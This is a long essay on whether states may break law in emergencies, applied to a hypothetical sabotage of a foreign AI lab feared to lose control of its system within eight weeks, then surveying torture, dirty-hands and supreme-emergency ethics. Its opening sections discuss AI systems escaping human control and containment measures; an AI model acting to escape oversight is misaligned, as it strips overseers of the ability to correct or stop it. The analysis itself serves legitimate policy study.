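# Emergency exceptions to the law when states act against dangerous technology projects

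## The question, and the distinctions it needs

An emergency exception is a claim that a state may break a rule it normally accepts because keeping the rule would allow a much greater harm. Governments have made this claim for torture, detention without trial and the bombing of cities, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades over whether it is ever justified. A state could also make the claim about a technology project in another country that it believes could cause a catastrophe. The quickest way to stop the project might be to wreck a building or a computer network there, perhaps killing people, but the state's own laws and rules it has accepted towards other states forbid that.

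The technology in this case is artificial intelligence. A hazardous AI project is an effort to build an AI system that a state believes, perhaps wrongly, could cause mass harm or escape human control. For "escape", Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, borrows the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, under which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of his framework, but he remarks that a response to a system entrenched around the world will need either coordination between states or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". Under a proposal by other writers, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would threaten such violations, in the form of sabotage, before any system has escaped, to deter one another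 from racing to superintelligence.

### The eight-week case

Suppose an intelligence service warns its government that a company in another country will lose control of a new AI system within eight weeks. A covert operation could disable the company's facility for six months. The operation would violate the host state's sovereignty and might kill some of the forty people on site. The host government denies that there is any danger.

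This case is messier than the ticking-bomb case, the thought experiment in which only torturing a captive will reveal a bomb in time to save many people. In that story the bomb exists and the captive knows where it is. Here the government is relying on a forecast of how a machine will behave, from an agency that may have one good source inside the company or may be guessing. Success would delay the project by six months, after which the company could start again. The forty people, some of whom are presumably guards and cleaners, have attacked nobody.

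Much also depends on which half of the loss-of-control definition the service means. If control would be extremely costly to regain, the government could spend the eight weeks preparing to contain the system after it gets out. Gruetzemacher lists measures for this, from isolating particular machines, to cutting networks and denying the system computing power, to shutting down electricity supplies, which would do terrible harm to the people who depend on them. If control would be impossible to regain, there is no response to prepare, and the government has to do everything before the system gets out. For these scenarios, Gruetzemacher proposes hardening infrastructure until control would be costly rather than impossible to regain. That seems sensible, but a state could hardly finish it in eight weeks.

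The host government's denial is plausible, since public disagreement of this kind already exists. In September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of several rival companies agreed. President Donald Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". A host government could hold that view sincerely or because the company pays a lot of tax, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which.

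### Four kinds of response

The mildest way for a state to act against a dangerous project is to regulate it, which breaks no rule. Ordinary regulation puts standing duties on every firm of a certain kind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which companies covered by the code must assess and mitigate. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to keep them secure and to report serious incidents promptly, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. Such rules work where a regulator can inspect firms and fine them. Some governments also want to regulate companies abroad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause that the British government tabled in October 2026 to let it inspect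 and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But a company with no British customers or assets could ignore the inspectors, because Britain would have little to take away from it.

Emergency powers granted by statute go further than ordinary regulation. A legislature decides in advance that an official may do something otherwise unlawful once a stated condition holds. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, combines the two. According to WLRN, it would require audits of AI developers, which is ordinary regulation, and would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying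 the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in late November 2026. China has a single law for all kinds of emergency, which divides the handling of an emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) considers AI catastrophes in the context of this law.

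A shutdown order under such a statute may be harsh or mistaken, but the official who signs it has permission and does not need to plead an exception. The difficulty arises when the project is in another country. In Britain, the peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling these powers a "vital safety net". The government rejected the proposal. According to TechRadar, one of its reasons was that blocking models at home would not stop people from building them elsewhere. In the eight-week case, the host government is best placed to issue a shutdown order but sees no reason to.

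Covert action is a state operation meant to change events abroad while hiding the state's part in it. The U.S. statute, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines it similarly but excludes several activities, including intelligence collection and traditional military activities. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. A clandestine operation conceals the activity itself, whereas a covert operation conceals who is behind it. The agent who copies the foreign company's test results is therefore doing clandestine work. The team that disables the facility is carrying out a covert action, because everyone will notice that the facility has stopped working, but the acting state hopes to hide its responsibility.

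Open force is an attack that the state acknowledges, such as an air strike on the same building. The physical damage could be identical, but a state that acknowledges an attack publicly claims a right to make it, and other states can examine and answer that claim. A state that denies an operation cannot very well argue in public that the operation was necessary. The boundary between covert action and open force can be unclear in practice. DeVine points out that American forces may conduct a secret operation as a "traditional military activity" if it is part of an existing or expected conflict in which the United States publicly acknowledges its overall role. The label affects when Congress is told. The intelligence committees must generally hear of a covert action before it starts, while the armed services committees generally hear of secret military operations after they have begun.

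### The rules at stake

An operation against the facility would be subject to at least five bodies of rules, which people who debate emergencies tend to lump together as "the law". Criminal law in the host state, and perhaps in the acting state, forbids killing and destroying property. Human rights law protects the lives of the forty people. The host state's sovereignty entitles it to decide what happens on its territory. The United Nations Charter's ban on force limits the violence one state may use against another, though whether a particular act of sabotage counts as force can be disputed. Finally, domestic law limits what a head of government may order without anyone else's consent.

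An exception to one of these is not an exception to all of them. In the United States, for example, the President may authorise a covert action only through a finding, a written determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The statute bars any finding from authorising a breach of the Constitution or of a federal statute. It contains no such bar for foreign law, but it cannot change foreign law either. An operation could therefore be properly authorised under US law and still be murder under the host state's law, as well as a wrong against the host state itself. Conversely, a jury might acquit the officer who planted the device because it accepts that he had no choice, but the acquittal would not settle what his government owes to the host state or to the families of the dead.

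### Justified, excused or forbidden

Criminal lawyers distinguish between a justification and an excuse. A justified act was the right thing to do, while an excused act was wrong but the agent escapes blame or punishment for it. A man who knocks down an attacker to save his own life has a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* gives an example of an excuse, in which an intruder threatens to shoot a householder unless she shoots somebody else. If she shoots, she does wrong, because the victim's right to life defeats her reasons for saving her own life. The law may still excuse her, since we do not expect more of a person in that position.

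The distinction matters a great deal to a government. If the sabotage in the eight-week case was justified, any other state with equally good evidence may do the same, including to the first state's own laboratories. A state that offers an excuse instead concedes that its operation was wrong and asks for leniency, which gives other states no permission to repeat it.

A justified act can still wrong someone, at least on a view that the same encyclopedia entry draws from the legal philosopher John Gardner. An attacker arguably has no right against necessary and proportionate defensive force. But a bystander has a right not to be harmed, even when harming her is the only way to save many others. Saving them may override that right, but she still has a complaint. Most of the forty look much more like bystanders than attackers. The engineers who know about the danger and keep working anyway are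 harder to classify.

Necessity is the claim that breaking a rule was the only way to avert a much greater harm, as when a driver runs a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital. Legal systems disagree about what follows if the claim succeeds. CJAD's *Necessity*, an entry in a collection of national criminal laws, reproduces the German rule. The danger must be imminent, there must be no other way to avert it, the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an adequate means to the end. A person who meets these conditions "does not act unlawfully", so necessity is a justification. Under the Swiss rule, in the English text of droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*, a person who could reasonably have been expected to give up the endangered interest receives a reduced penalty, and anyone else commits no offence. This rule is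 closer to an excuse. The American covert-action statute differs from both because it requires only that the action be necessary to support a foreign policy objective. A President can meet that test without showing that nothing else would work.

Harm is imminent when it is so close that no lawful alternative has time to work. German law allows self-defence only against an "imminent unlawful attack", as CJAD's *Self-defence* words it. A person may strike a man who is raising a knife, but not a man who has promised to come back with one in the spring, because there is time to call the police. Whether a harm eight weeks away is imminent therefore depends on how much of the lawful work can be done in that time. Eight weeks is enough for a private approach to the host government, for sharing some of the evidence, and perhaps for a joint inspection, but probably not for a treaty. If the host government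 refuses every approach in the first week, there may be no more lawful options in the remaining seven than in the last hour.

An absolute prohibition is a rule that no emergency or good consequence can override. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* gives the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as one candidate. Someone who holds that ban absolutely will condemn the deliberate bombing of German civilians early in the Second World War, even if the likely alternative was a Nazi victory. In the eight-week case, how the ban applies depends on the plan. If the saboteurs want to stop the machines and would be glad to find the building empty, they risk causing deaths but do not aim to, so the ban does not settle whether the sabotage is permissible. A plan to kill the engineers so that nobody can rebuild the machines would violate the ban.

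Advance authorisation is permission from a designated person or body before the act. The presidential finding is an example. If there is no time to write a finding before acting, the statute requires an official to record the President's decision as he makes it, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. Except in that case, a finding cannot approve an operation that has already happened. Judgment afterwards is review of a completed act by courts, the legislature or the public, and can lead to punishment or pardon. Two congressional committees exercised this kind of judgment in 1975 when they investigated the past conduct of American intelligence agencies, including some operations that Congress had never asked about at the time.

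### Three questions for every position

Anyone who takes a position on the eight-week case has to say whether the state may act, who decides, and who is held accountable. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A person might think the operation right and still refuse to let the head of government order it alone, since the only evidence comes from the service that wants to carry it out. Another might want every law to forbid it, but hope that a brave leader would break the law and then stand trial. Even someone who thinks the state must never act has to say what should happen to officials who act anyway, and whether their punishment should change if the warning proves true.

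## The ticking-bomb argument and the case for absolute bans

An absolute prohibition is easier to attack than a weaker rule, because one justified exception refutes it. For torture, the exception that critics offer is nearly always the ticking-bomb case. Scheppele (2010), in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, sets the usual version in Manhattan, with a nuclear bomb due to explode within hours. The argument for torturing the captive has five premises:

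1. The bomb exists and will explode unless somebody disarms it.
2. The captive knows where it is.
3. Under torture he will reveal the location in time.
4. Nothing else will work in time, including evacuating the city.
5. The lives saved outweigh the wrong done to him.

### What follows if the premises hold

All of these premises except the last are claims of fact. If they are true, the police can only choose between torturing one man and letting a city burn. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, will accept the last premise at once. Many other people will too, since whoever tells the story can make the city as large as necessary. In *A Defense of Torture*, Allhoff (2005) tries to avoid choosing between moral theories by asking what each of the leading ones would permit in the idealised case. He expects the most resistance from Kantians.

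The ticking-bomb argument does not require certainty either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on torture describes a bomb in London, where the police have only a reasonable chance of making a captive talk and would then probably be able to disarm it. The entry argues that there is still a substantial moral justification for torturing him, because thousands of lives are at stake.

McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, argues that the terrorist has made himself liable to torture, because he created the threat and could end it by speaking. Somebody will suffer for what he did, and justice requires that it be him. On this account, the police would not even violate his rights by torturing him. McMahan thinks that both sides misread the case as a simple trade of one man's pain against many deaths. On that reading, the police might just as well torture the terrorist's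 small child in front of him, if that would break him sooner. Levin (2018), in an essay first published in 1982, would similarly allow torture only of the obviously guilty, and only to save innocent people. He thought that paralysis was a greater danger to Western democracies than cruelty.

Defenders of the ticking-bomb argument need only one case in which an opponent would allow torture. Luban's *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), which opposes the argument, explains why. Once a person admits that she would torture the captive in that case, she can no longer claim that her opposition rests on principle, and can only argue about when torture is justified. Luban compares her to a vegetarian persuaded to eat an oyster because it has no nervous system.

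Absolutists about torture also have to explain why they aren't absolutists about killing. Almost everyone accepts that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Yet according to the encyclopedia entry, torture can be brief, and the victim may go on to live a long and happy life, unlike someone who is killed. If killing is sometimes worse than torture and sometimes permissible, it is hard to see how torture could never be permissible.

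### Shue on the defenceless captive

Henry Shue, an American philosopher, answered this in his 1978 essay *Torture*. According to course notes from Pomona College, Shue proposed that killing in a just war can be justified only if the victim isn't defenceless. An enemy soldier can shoot back or run away, but a torturer attacks a captive who can no longer resist. So torture can be wrong in a way that killing in battle isn't, even if the soldier dies and the captive survives.

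Shue admitted that this was a romantic picture of war. Armies bomb barracks at night, and a sleeping soldier is as defenseless as a prisoner. Another objection is that the captive can end the torture by talking. Shue replied that a captive who knows nothing cannot do so, because he cannot prove his ignorance, while a committed enemy can do so only by betraying what he cares about most.

The encyclopedia entry takes the objection further, arguing that the terrorist, by keeping silent, is preventing the police from stopping his attack and so is still in the process of committing murder. That seems right about the man in the story, who is disarmed only in the sense that he has no weapon on him. The argument is much weaker when applied to someone who only might know something.

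Shue did not think the defencelessness argument settled every case. In 1978 he conceded that he could not deny that torture was permissible in a case exactly like the philosophers' example. But he questioned whether the concession mattered, since artificial cases may make bad ethics just as hard cases make bad law. Common Dreams (2009) quotes the passage in which he compares the example with a real decision about torture. In the example, the device is wired correctly and the captive is the perpetrator, whereas a real interrogator would have a suspect. Shue's position later hardened, and the encyclopedia lists a 2016 work of his among those arguing that torture can never be morally justified.

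### Luban on certainty and trained staff

Luban uses a real case to make the complaint about artificial cases more specific. In 1995 the Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker, and what he told them thwarted an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and assassinate the Pope. The police had tortured him for weeks before they knew of any specific plot, breaking most of his ribs, and they were surprised that he survived. People who defend torture can fairly say that it saved thousands of lives, but Luban argues that the plot cannot justify the police's decision, because they made it without knowing about the plot and, for all they knew, were torturing a man to death for nothing.

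Without certainty that torture will save lives, its defender has to weigh the odds. A one per cent chance of saving a thousand lives is worth ten lives on average, and Luban asks whether an interrogator may therefore torture up to nine people for that chance. If only one of fifty prisoners knows where a terrorist leader is hiding, may the interrogator torture all fifty? If he is willing to torture the forty-nine who don't know, it is difficult to say why he should spare a suspect's children, who are no more innocent.

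McMahan agrees that the ticking-bomb story is unrealistic but thinks absolutists must still defend their position. Governments do capture people whom they reasonably believe to be guilty of terrorist atrocities and who might know about the next one. If an official refuses to torture such a captive and thousands then die, the official will want to know why refusing was right, and the story's lack of realism would not be much of an explanation.

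The encyclopedia entry also describes a case from a former Australian police officer. A man stole a car on a very hot day with a three-year-old asleep in the back, abandoned it, and would not tell the police where. They beat him until he did, and found the child dehydrated but alive. Nearly all the premises of the ticking-bomb argument held here, so the claim that such cases never happen is too strong. But only one life was at stake, so anyone who accepts the beating accepts torture to prevent far less than the destruction of a city. Police face situations like this much more often than nuclear bombs. The officers left the beating out of their statements, so no court considered whether it was justified.

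Luban's other objection is that a government needs trained staff and standing rules to torture competently. The ticking-bomb story describes one desperate decision by people who would normally never torture anyone. Real interrogators work under policies and guidelines. Somebody has to train them and find doctors to keep the captives alive, and the person who decides that an emergency exists is not usually the one in the room. Senior officials also prefer not to know the details. Luban gives the example of Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, where intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner had "a bad night" and left them to work out what that meant.

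Luban thinks torture normally escalates. In Argentina's Dirty War, militant cells fled once a member had been missing for forty-eight hours, so the interrogators at first had a real deadline. By the end, young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture. Argentina was a military dictatorship, so Israel is a better guide to what a democracy would do. Its Supreme Court had consented to milder methods, but by the time it backed away from them in 1999, Luban says, interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. His objection applies to any standing system, including Alan Dershowitz's torture warrants, but it is weaker against a single officer who breaks the law only once.

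### Waldron on what the ban stands for

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more concerned with how an exception would affect the rest of the law. His *Torture and Positive Law* (2004) argues that the ban on torture is a "legal archetype", a rule that expresses the point of a much larger body of law. The abstract of the published version, which appears in Jus Cogens' *Recent Scholarship* (2005), describes that point as a commitment to "non-brutality". Law may use force on people, but it should not work by terrorising them or breaking their will.

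Judges also use the archetype when they decide cases about other kinds of mistreatment. In 1952, the United States Supreme Court condemned the police for having a suspect's stomach pumped to recover drugs, and compared the method to the rack. The comparison would prove much less if the rack were sometimes lawful. A government that legalised torture for one captive would therefore weaken the protection of people whom nobody proposes to torture.

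*Reflections on Waldron's Archetypes*, a 2011 critique, objects that the archetype can make a real difference to the legal order only if "brutality" covers a wide range of things. The worry is reasonable, because a country can keep its ban on torture and still run savage prisons. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, claims that Waldron's arguments either depend on religious conviction or support only a form of rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow whichever rules have the best results. If they support only rule utilitarianism, his case for the ban depends on the prediction that breaking it will do more harm than good.

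Waldron's readers disagree about how absolute his position is. Mendus takes him to hold that some moral principles have no exceptions. Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, says that Waldron admits torture may be morally defensible in the most extreme circumstances and insists only that it should never be lawful.

McMahan openly holds the position that Osiel describes. He accepts that torture would be right in the ticking-bomb case but still wants domestic and international law to ban it without exceptions. If a real ticking-bomb case arose, he says, nobody would let a city be destroyed in order to obey a statute. Officials are tempted to torture when far less is at stake, and those are the cases the law has to deal with. This seems the strongest argument for an absolute legal ban, since it holds even if the ticking-bomb argument succeeds.

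### The treaties and the Frankfurt kidnapping

International law bans torture absolutely. Under Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture, quoted in Dissent's *The Debate on Torture*, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, including war, the threat of war and public emergency. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights also prohibits torture, along with inhuman or degrading treatment. Article 15 lets a state suspend many of its obligations in a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but the state cannot suspend Article 3. The European Convention treats killing differently, since Article 15 makes an allowance for deaths that result from lawful acts of war.

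The European Court of Human Rights applied these articles to a case much like the ticking bomb. In September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, hid the body and demanded a ransom from the family. The police arrested him after he collected the money. They thought the boy might still be alive, but Gäfgen would not say where he was. Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and, if necessary, to inflict it. Within about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where the body was.

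Several of the premises held. The police had the right man, he had the information, and the threat of torture quickly got it out of him. But the victim was already dead, which the police had no way of knowing. It is also doubtful that only such a threat would have worked, since some of Daschner's department heads had opposed the use of force.

Daschner recorded his order in the police file. In 2004 a German court convicted the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) recounts. The German court cautioned both men and set fines of €3,600 for the officer and €10,800 for Daschner, payable only if they offended again. It rejected the defence that necessity justified the threat, but took into account that they had been trying to save a child.

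In 2010 the Grand Chamber, the European court's highest formation, held that Article 3 applies even when somebody's life is at risk. It classed the threat as inhuman treatment, one step below torture. It also found the punishment almost token and too light to deter other officers, and criticised Daschner's later appointment to head a police authority. Gäfgen's murder conviction stood because the trial court had excluded the confessions he made under the influence of the threat, and he confessed again at trial. According to ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010), the judges split eleven to six on both the ill-treatment and the fairness of the trial.

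The six dissenting judges did not want an exception for emergencies. The partly dissenting opinion on ill-treatment, from the European Court of Human Rights (2010), says that the judges, the German courts and the German government all agreed that the threat was inhuman treatment. The dissenters thought Germany had already sufficiently acknowledged the wrong. The case therefore leaves the ban intact but the penalty for breaking it uncertain. A German officer reading the 2004 sentence could have concluded that threatening a kidnapper would leave him with a criminal record but nothing to pay.

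### The hijacked airliner

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany drafted a law that let its air force shoot down a passenger plane if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, both because of a limit on using military weapons inside Germany and because shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity.

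The government's best argument was that the passengers were going to die anyway. The court answered that a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that the state would be treating the passengers as objects in an operation to save others. It also doubted this prediction, because a minister would have to give the order within minutes, probably before anyone knew for certain what was happening on board. But the court would have allowed force against a plane carrying only the attackers, since they had chosen to create the danger and could end it. This reasoning is close to McMahan's idea of liability.

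The court left open two questions that matter for emergencies: how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway, and whether citizens might owe a greater sacrifice when an attack aims to destroy the political community itself. It did not decide the second because the aviation law was not about attacks of that kind.

### Rules with a threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Many philosophers want to keep such strong rules without having to allow a catastrophe. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the traditional Catholic view that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view that a rule may yield if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. The second view, called threshold deontology, holds that the rule applies until the stakes pass some level. If the threshold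 is a thousand lives, an official may not torture a captive to save two hundred people but may do so to save a city.

Why should the threshold be a thousand? Torture would be forbidden to save 999 lives but permissible to save 1,000, although nobody thinks that saving one life would be enough by itself. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) sets out a more basic complaint from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, that thresholds are ad hoc. He argues that deontologists add them to escape embarrassing counterexamples, and that nothing in the rest of their theory requires them.

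Part of this charge is easy to answer, because a threshold can be blurred and still give clear answers in most cases. Nobody can say how many grains make a heap, but three grains are not a heap and a lorryload is. The threshold can also vary with the wrong in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a sliding-scale version on which it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. A deontologist can answer the charge of being ad hoc by saying that the rule against torture exists because people matter, and that the thousand people in danger matter too.

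Cook suggests finding thresholds by appealing democratically to people's common moral intuitions. This is less convincing for torture, because those intuitions are unreliable when people are frightened. Luban cites a survey from November 2001 in which 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects, a much broader group than captives who have planted a bomb.

Absolutists also have to draw some lines that are hard to defend. McMahan asks why inflicting pain just severe enough to count as torture can never be justified, when inflicting slightly less pain sometimes can. He also asks how sure a person must be that someone is not innocent before killing him. If a five per cent chance of innocence is acceptable, the ban on killing the innocent is not really absolute. If no chance is acceptable, the ban covers all intentional killing, including killing a man who is about to murder a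 child.

These replies make threshold deontology a respectable theory, but it is still not a safe rule to give a government. McMahan finds the theory more plausible than plain consequentialism, but worries that nobody can show that an official has misjudged something as vague as a "substantially greater" evil. A government that wants to act will tend to conclude that the stakes are high enough.

### The verdict on the eight-week case

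Suppose that in the eight-week case the intelligence service catches one of the company's engineers and wants to torture him to find out where the company keeps its backup copies. An absolutist would forbid this even with only eight minutes left. The treaties also forbid it, however urgent the case. Many absolutists would also forbid a plan to kill the engineers. The law is less strict about killing, which it sometimes permits in self-defence and in war.

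The case is harder if the plan is to destroy the machines while the forty people on site are in the building. A pilot who shoots down an airliner may not want the passengers to die either, but the German court still ruled against allowing the shootdown. Its reasoning seems to apply to an explosion that is certain to kill the people inside. It gives much less guidance about an operation with a small risk of killing a guard, because governments impose small risks on people all the time.

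These absolute bans barely apply to an attack on an empty building, because a computer is not a defenceless captive and wrecking it does not break anyone's will. Luban's warning about trained staff and secrecy might still apply to a permanent sabotage unit, but it concerns how such units behave over time and does not make each operation wrong in itself. Someone who objects to disabling the machines will have to rely on the host state's sovereignty or on the ban on force between states, which already has an exception for self-defence.

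## Dirty hands and supreme emergency

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that a leader can be right to order torture and still commit a moral crime by ordering it. He called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. A threshold deontologist, by contrast, holds that an official who orders torture when the stakes are high enough has done nothing wrong.

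### The order to torture

Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His first decision is whether to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows or probably knows the location of several bombs in apartment buildings around the city, which will go off within 24 hours. He gives the order, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so while running for office.

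Walzer would not want a leader who refused to order the torture, because the office makes its holder responsible for the people in the apartments. But he also thinks that the politician who orders it is guilty, and that sadness is too mild a response, because sadness is what St Augustine's good soldier feels about killing in a just war, which Augustine does not consider wrong. McMahan argues that a terrorist makes himself liable to torture, but this would not do much to clear the politician. Walzer leaves open whether the rebel leader had anything to do with the bombs, and suggests that he may have opposed the campaign in meetings.

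Utilitarians can explain the guilt as a useful feeling, since people who feel guilty about breaking rules will break them only when disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer replies that people who accept this explanation will tend to lose the feeling, because they have no reason to feel guilty once they learn that they are innocent and that their guilt is merely good for society.

He compares two members of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks. The first believes the execution is right, and can fairly take comfort in not knowing whether he fired a real bullet. The second believes the prisoner is innocent but takes part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him too, he probably didn't hold that belief very seriously.

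Walzer argues that a good result does not clear a politician of guilt. He rejects the view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a leader may set aside his guilt if he achieves the good he hoped for. Walzer answers that the victims might absolve the leader, but later events cannot. In the eight-week case, a head of government whose sabotage killed two cleaners would therefore remain guilty even if investigators later found that the AI system had been days from escaping.

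### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compares three answers to the question of what should happen to a leader like this. The first is Machiavelli's, who taught that a prince must learn "how not to be good". Romulus, for example, had to murder his brother to found Rome. A founder who succeeds receives power and glory, and everyone forgets his crimes. On Walzer's reading, Machiavelli never denies that they were crimes, but he doesn't say what the prince thinks of himself, and only prudence limits what the prince will do next.

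The German sociologist Max Weber described a tragic hero who knowingly gives up his soul to do good by violent means and suffers for it ever after. Walzer values this self-awareness but distrusts the suffering, because the hero decides how much he suffers. A leader can always say that nobody knows how much he has suffered for a decision, and others have no way to check whether he is telling the truth.

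In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries kill and then go willingly to the scaffold. Their execution atones for the killing, and they die happy. Walzer finds this extreme, but takes from it a milder idea, similar to civil disobedience, in which someone breaks a rule because he thinks he should, admits it, and accepts the penalty. We would honour him for the good he did and punish him for the bad.

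Walzer prefers this third model because it makes people imagine a punishment that fits the crime, which requires looking closely at the crime. It also suits the uncertainty of politics, since leaders commit crimes that they only *think* are necessary, and a known penalty might stop them from doing so too quickly or too often. But Walzer admits that while a state punishes civil disobedience, hardly anyone punishes a head of government for breaking a moral rule. He can offer only public argument and political activity in place of Camus's executioner.

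### Can one act be both required and wrong?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks the idea of dirty hands is a "conceptual confusion", according to C. A. J. Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject. In Nielsen's view, a politician who orders torture when it is the lesser evil does what he ought to do, and so does nothing wrong. He will feel guilty, but that doesn't mean he is guilty.

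The usual reply is that an overridden duty leaves a moral remainder, something still owed. Walzer says that the rules we override "still stand", and he cites Robert Nozick's suggestion that breaking one for good reasons may leave a duty to make reparations. It is not contradictory to call the act both required and wrong, because "required" answers the question of what to do, while "wrong" describes what the act did to the captive.

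This reply works better for compensation than for guilt. A driver who swerves through a farmer's fence to avoid a child owes the farmer a new fence, but nobody would say he had committed a crime against the farmer. Walzer needs more than a duty to compensate, because he holds that his politician deserves a penalty. *Political Violence* (2023) gives a reason to think the remainder is larger in politics. Leaders tend to justify violence by appealing to the value of a whole moral order, and because the weight of such an end is indeterminate, they can't easily show that it has cancelled the evil of the violence.

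Coady considers another way out of the contradiction. The order to torture would be morally wrong, but necessity, which is separate from morality, would override morality and require it. He thinks this view is coherent but may well be false. His example is Hanna Levy-Haas, a prisoner in the Belsen concentration camp, who recorded an argument with a fellow Marxist. The other Marxist claimed that morality no longer applied in the camp because survival came first. Levy-Haas understood this claim but refused to accept it, because it meant betraying her principles to save herself.

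### Walzer's second threshold

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) applies similar reasoning to the deliberate killing of civilians. He took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and limited it to dangers that are both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". An army facing an ordinary defeat does not meet the second condition, since a country may lose territory or pay an indemnity and carry on. Even when both conditions hold, a state may not attack innocent people while other means of fighting and winning are available.

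His test case is the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 British orders forbade indiscriminate bombing, but by early 1942 crews had instructions to aim at residential areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Britain adopted the policy partly for technical reasons. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A city was about the smallest thing the bombers could reliably hit, and Britain had no other offensive weapon against Germany.

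Walzer rejects revenge as a justification. He also doubts Churchill's claim that the public needed revenge, citing a 1941 poll in which about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas wanted reprisals, against 45 per cent in central London. He takes the military argument more seriously. He calls Nazism a threat to "everything decent in our lives", and from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942 Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Walzer thinks Britain could override the rights of German civilians if bombing cities was the only way to keep a real chance of defeating Hitler, but that the bombing was wrong once a German victory no longer seemed likely.

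Walzer would extend the supreme emergency doctrine to a danger that threatened only one nation, though with "hesitation and worry". He argues that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but not their countrymen.

This threshold is far higher than the one in the 1973 article, where bombs in some apartment buildings were enough. In another example from that article, a candidate dirties his hands by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt party boss in return for election help. In a later essay, which Coady quotes, Walzer wrote that dirty hands are impermissible when anything less than the "ongoingness of the community" is at stake. Taken literally, this would forbid the politician in the 1973 article to give his order.

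### Three attempts to narrow the doctrine

Coady mainly objects that Walzer conflates the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. A threat to massacre everyone creates great pressure to break any rule. But foreign occupation, even a harsh one, usually leaves people alive to adapt, and Coady doesn't see why avoiding it would justify slaughtering innocents. He also asks why only states should have the exemption. A stateless people may face destruction too, and then the argument would license terrorism on its behalf. Walzer later conceded this for groups facing genocide. Coady points out that a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British, so Walzer seems to hold Britain to a looser standard than stateless groups.

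*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers the possibility that an enemy could use the same argument. In the eight-week case, the host government might also claim an emergency because it believes that losing its AI company would leave it at the mercy of a rival.

Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, keeps the structure of Walzer's doctrine but finds it too vague. He would allow an exception only for what he calls a moral disaster, which is more specific and much less permissive, and concludes that deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong". He argues that the British bombing did not qualify at any stage, and calls it an "unmitigated atrocity" that compromised the cause the Allies were fighting for.

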